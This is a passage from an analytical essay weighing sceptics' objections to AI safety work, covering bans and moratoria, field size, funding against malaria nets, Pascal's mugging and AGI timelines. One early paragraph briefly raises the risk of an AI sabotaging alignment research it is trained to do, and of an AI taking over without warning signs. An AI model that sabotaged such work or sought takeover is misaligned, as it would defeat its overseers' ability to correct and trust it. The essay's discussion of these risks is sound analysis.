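A commenter called Raemon similarly argued that companies will sooner or later solve any safety problem that hurts their sales, so people who care about safety gain little by solving it early and may speed the companies up. Raemon thought they should work on problems that are harder to see and less profitable to solve. Another commenter objected that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough for the world to wait for a solution, so early work on it could still matter.

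Safety work is hardest to distinguish from capabilities work when companies train AI to do alignment research. Ngo considers this extremely similar to training AI to do capabilities research, and *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* lists it among probable repeat mistakes. Marks defends the plan, arguing that each generation of AI would help people make the next one safe, provided that it is capable enough and doesn't sabotage the work. Ngo answers that nobody has a reliable signal of how close an AI is to taking over, so a company could believe the plan was working until it failed.

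Some of the criticism is aimed at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who now runs the company, earlier led the scaling up of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Ngo argues that Amodei, by racing for OpenAI, did much to create the problem he now says he is solving by racing for Anthropic. The same list of probable repeat mistakes includes trusting Anthropic too much, as the field once trusted OpenAI.

Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT. But OpenAI then released ChatGPT, so one company's restraint caused little delay.

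### A ban and the rogue researcher

One of Trötzmüller's interviewees had asked why, if the risk is so large, nobody was talking about "a total ban on AI development", and had never really got an answer. The question casts doubt on whether people who warn about the risk are sincere. It also suggests that a ban, which would restrain every company at once, would do more good than safety research.

Silence about a ban is poor evidence of insincerity, because people had other reasons to keep quiet. Ngo recalls strongly downvoting one of the few pre-ChatGPT posts about the field's reluctance to criticize AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

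The lack of discussion about slowing AI down didn't last long. Three weeks after the interviews appeared, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed why the field wasn't trying to do it. The post, also an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), compared AI safety to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, was soon working on an answer, which she discussed on the podcast The Inside View.

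Carl Shulman, who wrote some of the early papers on AI risk, has argued that a pause in AI development will have much more effect later, and that a voluntary pause now might use up the chance. This assumes that the willingness to pause is limited, but it might equally grow as governments learn how to enforce a limit.

Another interviewee thought that no control could work. In their view, a rogue researcher could build AGI in secret, just as somebody may already have secretly cloned a human, and preventing it would require limiting every computer in the world. If that is right, a ban would fail too, so a sceptic can't fully accept both this objection and the argument that a ban would be better than safety work.

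Rogue researchers are a problem for safety research too, because a safety method helps only if the developer uses it. But someone who breaks the law to build an AGI presumably still wants it to obey, and might well use a method that was public and inexpensive to apply.

The comparison with cloning partly supports a ban. If anyone has cloned a human, they have kept it secret, and no industry has grown up around it. However, a ban on AGI would have to be much stricter because, unlike a secret clone, which is no danger to anyone, a single AGI built in secret might endanger everyone.

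A lone researcher would also struggle to get the hardware. Ngo quotes a comparison in which five technology companies' capital spending is greater than the world's investment in oil and gas production. Data centres on that scale are hard to hide. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI commented that the group had always asked for international agreements to restrict computing power through the supply chain, with checks and enforcement. The restrictions would have to tighten as researchers found cheaper ways to train models. Governments may be harder to stop than rogue researchers, and one commenter expected classified research to continue even if commercial research stopped.

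Even a ban that only partly works could do more good than research. In the invented example, a ban that delays AGI by four years cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, twice as much as the research programme. But the delay helps only if people use it to prepare, and much of that preparation is safety research.

Research also affects the chances of a ban. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Karnofsky, who expects alignment research to shape policy through "how tractable it looks". Encouraging results could weaken the case for a ban, even if they don't carry over to more capable systems.

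In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a partial halt, an immediate moratorium on building and expanding AI data centres. According to MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026), the moratorium would end only once AI was safe and effective, its gains reached workers, and data centres did not raise utility prices or harm communities or the environment. Much of the public support for such a moratorium may have little to do with concern about extinction. In a Fox News poll of 1,003 registered voters that July, 70% opposed a data centre in their own community.

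In August, Representative Ro Khanna proposed a milder measure, a resolution for a Data Center Bill of Rights. According to MINT Research, he wants to protect people's right to oppose data centres.

Both proposals fall well short of the interviewee's total ban. The bill would let companies keep training models in their existing data centres, and a simple House resolution like Khanna's does not have the force of law. Ngo admires the campaigners for a pause but worries about how politicians would use the idea. He can easily imagine a "Pause AI" law that in practice lets only the president's favourite company go ahead, or puts all AI development under military control.

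## Whether the money and people would do more good elsewhere

Several of the people Trötzmüller interviewed thought that additional money and people should go to something other than AI safety, a view one can hold even while accepting that safety research works and does no harm. They thought that AI safety already had enough people, that the risk was too small to deserve so much effort, or that malaria, nuclear weapons and bioweapons should take priority.

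### Enough people already

One interviewee had met AI safety researchers, found them "truly amazing" and thought they had all the people and money they needed. Another thought current and future resources would probably be enough to fix the problem.

Neither said how big the field was. A few weeks earlier, Trevor Levin had estimated in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022) that only 100 to 200 people did technical safety research full-time. He thought EAs overestimate the number because these researchers are visible within the movement. Newcomers compare themselves with the researchers and decide that their own talents lie elsewhere, though part of the gap is vocabulary they could learn in a couple of weeks. He wanted most people early in their careers to try the research for a few months. He commented under Trötzmüller's post that some people stay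 out of the field because they think it is full, even though they reject nearly every other argument in the post.

Levin saw a possible flaw in his own argument. Some researchers believe that alignment needs a handful of people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, and that anyone less gifted gets in the way. If they are right, the field could be very short of people and still have no use for almost everyone who wants to join. Levin found the opposite view, which he attributed to people at Redwood Research and Anthropic, credible enough to think that others should try.

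In May 2023 he withdrew his conclusion. He now thought most early-career EAs should work on AI governance, unless they had exceptional research talent or a very strong fit for something else. Governance now seemed more tractable to him, and alignment research less so. His new view concedes something to people who doubt alignment research, but not to people who think AI safety as a whole has enough workers.

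The field has grown a lot since then. A count of staff at AI safety organizations found the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. If returns are logarithmic, the value of one more worker is inversely proportional to the number already there:

400 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 0.36

Other things being equal, somebody who joined in 2025 therefore added about 36% as much as somebody who joined in 2022. Non-technical work, which includes governance, grew from about 100 people to 500, while technical research grew from 300 to 600. Governance was much less crowded than technical research in 2022, but most of that advantage had gone by the time Levin's new advice had been out for two years.

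The totals are rough because they leave out academics who work on safety outside safety organizations and include people who spend much of their time on other things. But the field has clearly become less neglected, so someone who found the case for joining only just convincing in 2022 needs a new reason now. Believing that the problem is about 2.75 times as important or tractable as it seemed then would be enough. 80,000 Hours has moved in that direction and now expects powerful systems sooner than it once did, according to Qureshi (2025) in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*. 80,000 Hours still gives the problem its highest priority and calls it neglected.

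### More applicants than jobs

Another interviewee complained that EA was pushing more people towards AI safety than the field could employ. Some of them would have been better at something else, and those who failed to get a job might feel guilty.

This looks right for young researchers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Still, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should complete such programmes in 2026, about twice as many as the field employed the year before. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 round and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. These fellowships offer training rather than jobs. MATS says that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work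 in AI safety, but MATS is prestigious, and those fellows had fewer competitors.

Employers nevertheless struggle to fill posts. John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, found that organizations lack senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they hire only people who need little supervision. Many also expect AI to take over much of the junior technical work within two to five years. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites anecdotal evidence that jobs for generalists can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable.

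The advice to go into AI safety may be good for an experienced manager and bad for a new graduate. But trying it out would sacrifice fairly little of a career's impact. Benjamin Todd, commenting on Levin's essay, estimated that a year's delay reduces that impact by about 6.6%, assuming AI has a 5% chance each year of making later work pointless and a person's productivity grows by 30% a year up to a limit. On those assumptions, a three-month trial would reduce it by less than 2%. People lose more when they keep applying for years because they believe nothing else counts.

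### Prize money and malaria nets

An interviewee who had come to EA through global poverty objected to prizes worth thousands of dollars for imagining hypothetical AI worlds. The idea was that the entries might inspire people, but the interviewee thought this causal chain was "tenuous at best" and asked how many children the money could have saved.

The good that money could do elsewhere can be estimated. GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) estimates that saving a life costs $3,500 to $5,500, depending on which of its top charities does the work. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August that it and GiveWell would spend $276 million on bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the nets to prevent about 67,000 deaths at roughly $4,100 each, which is within the same range.

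At $5,000 per life, a prize fund of $100,000 could have saved 20 people. There are about 8 billion people alive, so a cut in the risk of extinction saves 20 of them on average if it is this large:

20 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 400 million

At $3,500 per life the figure is 1 in 280 million. If future generations count too, a much smaller cut would do.

Almost any positive estimate of what safety work achieves will meet this standard. Suppose $1 billion of it lowers the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. On average, each $100,000 then lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million. With 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 80 lives, four times the 20 lives.

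A sceptic can answer that the bar is too low to be useful. Nobody could ever detect an effect of 1 in 400 million, so good projects and silly ones alike would pass. This also assumes that the effect is positive. Suppose the contest could raise or lower the risk by 1 in 10 million, since a vivid picture of an AI future could inspire a safety researcher or somebody who wants to build the AI. To match the 20 lives, it would need a 51.25% chance of helping and a 48.75% chance of doing harm, so the whole case for it depends on telling 51% from 50%.

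Estimates are unreliable even for much more ordinary grants. GiveWell and its largest donor, Coefficient Giving, have assessed samples of each other's grants. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that their estimates differed by about 11% on average for GiveWell's grants, which mostly pay for well-tested health programmes, and by a factor of about three for Coefficient Giving's, which include many riskier bets on policy and research. An estimate for the AI contest could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

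The interviewee was right about the prizes, and I think most donors would agree, but the argument doesn't apply to all AI safety work. People can at least check whether outside testers get access to a model and find something dangerous. A donor convinced by the objection has a reason to drop the projects with the vaguest benefits, but can still fund the others.

### Small risks and Pascal's mugging

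One interviewee said that people should definitely work on AGI safety if resources were infinite, but that the work was hard to justify with finite resources because we don't know enough about the risk and the risk is "vanishingly small". But somebody who knows little about a risk can't be sure that it is tiny.

At $5,000 per life, $1 billion spent on malaria nets saves 200,000 people, or 1 in 40,000 of those now alive. If the risk of extinction from AI is smaller than that, spending the $1 billion on AI safety saves fewer lives in expectation, even if it removes the risk completely. If the risk is 1%, the safety spending has to remove only a 400th of it to match the nets. This comparison counts only people alive now and assumes that the last net does as much good as the first.

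Another interviewee called the case for AI safety a Pascal's mugging "as we don't have enough evidence". In a Pascal's mugging, a decision rests on a tiny, unsupported probability of an enormous gain or loss. One donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe is always tiny, but so is one voter's chance of deciding an election, and few people consider voting a Pascal's mugging. The objection is fair only if the whole effort has a tiny chance of mattering, or if people have made up that chance.

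Some interviewees thought people had made up their estimates of the risk from AI. One complained that writers such as Yudkowsky "throw a lot of numbers around" that reflect only their beliefs. That is largely true, because there are no past extinctions by AI on which to base an estimate. But a donor who refuses to guess still has to decide where the money goes, and giving nothing to AI safety makes sense only if it has a lower expected benefit than the alternatives.

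Some of the disagreement has little to do with AI, since two people who agree about every fact could still give to different causes if they differ in how much risk of failure they accept. In the movement's 2024 survey, respondents on average leaned towards supporting interventions with a low probability of success and a high impact, and those who did so tended to rate AI risk higher. Respondents were on average neutral about accepting a greater chance of achieving nothing in exchange for a higher expected value.

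Some interviewees also worried about harm from narrow AI, which does a single kind of task. One wanted EA to focus on targeted advertising and how Facebook had "divided society", and considered the danger from AGI "staggeringly unlikely". Another feared that powerful narrow systems might also cause catastrophes. A third wanted more money for narrow AI safety but acknowledged it would do less to prevent extinction.

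Whether advertising deserves more attention than extinction again depends mostly on how likely extinction is. The complaint about other catastrophes is harder to dismiss, because an AI system doesn't need general intelligence to help someone attack a power grid or design a virus. Funders have since taken up some of these concerns. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, funds work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, as well as model safety.

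### Money for AI and money for global health

One interviewee noticed that AI safety was now a close second to global health in Open Philanthropy's grants, and wanted a justification in proportion to the money. Another thought an economic crisis was coming and that EA would soon have less to spend.

Funding still grew after the crisis. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave away more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The best guess from public records is that about $400 million of this went to AI safety, and that about $1 billion will in 2026. But the letter, written in March, says that spending on AI may not rise dramatically in 2026.

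Funding for global health has grown as well. GiveWell raised $616 million in the year to January 2026, 49% more than in the previous year, and directed $427 million to charities, up 8%, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). Coefficient Giving contributed $100 million that year, a quarter of the estimate for its AI safety grants, though it also funds global health in other ways. In July it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it described as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state" in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

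So AI safety hasn't shrunk the budget for global health, but it may have slowed its growth. In 2023 Coefficient Giving raised the standard that its health and wellbeing grants had to meet, partly because it was shifting money between its programmes. It didn't say whether the money went to AI. In 2026 it halved the standard, mainly because it expects much more money from donors in future. Rapid progress in AI was a secondary reason. If advanced AI goes well, it could make the world so rich that later donations matter less, which is a reason to buy malaria nets now.

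Extra money for AI safety has probably become less useful relative to the alternatives, though. Best guesses for the field's main funders total roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar in 2026 does about 31% as much good as it did a year earlier. GiveWell also expects to more than double its grants, from $418 million to perhaps $1 billion. It has lowered its minimum standard from eight times its benchmark to six, according to *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Its weakest grants should therefore still do three-quarters as much good per dollar as before, although it may lower the standard again. The 31% figure depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and Coefficient Giving did find that technical safety research was short of money in early 2025, when it more than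 tripled its spending there. But nets seem to absorb extra money well, and a donor who was torn in 2022 has a better case for choosing them now.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the same March letter that he had at first doubted whether AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He changed his mind as AI kept improving faster than he expected. That is better evidence that the problem is important than that the grants are valuable. Berger also admits that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of change for making AI go well and is spreading its money across different approaches. The interviewee could fairly reply that $1 billion needs a stronger justification, especially as Coefficient Giving probably provides over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, so its mistakes could misdirect much of the field.

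Ordinary EAs are more evenly divided than the grants might suggest. In the 2024 survey, 35% called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. When asked to divide the movement's resources, highly engaged respondents gave 39% to longtermist causes, which include AI, and 30% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents gave 30% to longtermist causes and 46% to near-term help. Knowing the arguments for longtermist causes better may make people more likely to accept them, or people who already accept them may get more involved.

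Some interviewees suspected that self-interest played a part. One pointed out that people in AI research were asking a charitable movement to fund the field "that gives them their jobs", and that outsiders might take this for fraud. Another thought people enjoyed the status of working on such a big problem and had invested too much to admit that it was less serious than they had believed. Some people do have a financial motive. Berger writes that some of those his organization tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. Employees of malaria charities also depend on donors for their wages, but a donor can check whether the nets arrived. Donors to AI safety have to rely much more on the judgement of people inside the field, so it makes sense to give more weight to the views of those who would lose nothing by changing their minds.

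### How soon AGI will come

One interviewee would have prioritized nuclear war and bioweapons over AI because they thought AGI was so far off. They didn't expect it within 50 years and thought people would have time to solve the safety problems later, while those weapons were dangerous already. If AGI were coming in 50 to 60 years, which this person counted as soon, they thought safety research would make a lot of sense.

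The reasoning is sound if the date is right, but it requires a lot of confidence in the date. Todd suggested treating AGI as having a fixed chance of arriving each year. On that model, someone who gives it a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years must also give it a 24% chance of arriving within 20.

Trötzmüller asked what would follow if AGI came in 20 years. An interviewee answered that people should then "invest a lot of effort, even if it's not likely to succeed". Since the interviews, 80,000 Hours and others have come to expect AGI sooner. Berger writes that the leaders of Coefficient Giving have been paying more attention to the possibility that AGI is close, and that one of them, Claire Zabel, is building a team to prepare for it.

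The interviewee distrusted AI predictions because so many had failed, but more recently forecasters have often underestimated progress. Berger writes that new models have reached benchmarks much faster than most forecasters and domain experts predicted, and that people who expected AGI soon have predicted events much more accurately than he did. AGI may still be far off, but anyone who held the interviewee's view and now expects AGI within 20 years should, by their own standard, support a large effort.

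Short timelines favour some kinds of safety work more than others. They strengthen the case for funding experienced teams more than the case for recruiting undergraduates, because a student who starts training now may need years before leading a research project.

They also do not make nuclear war or a pandemic any less likely. Another interviewee warned that attention to AI should not lead people to ignore such risks, and the surveys partly support this worry. EAs gave AI a higher priority in 2024 than in 2022, but rated nuclear security and biosecurity lower.
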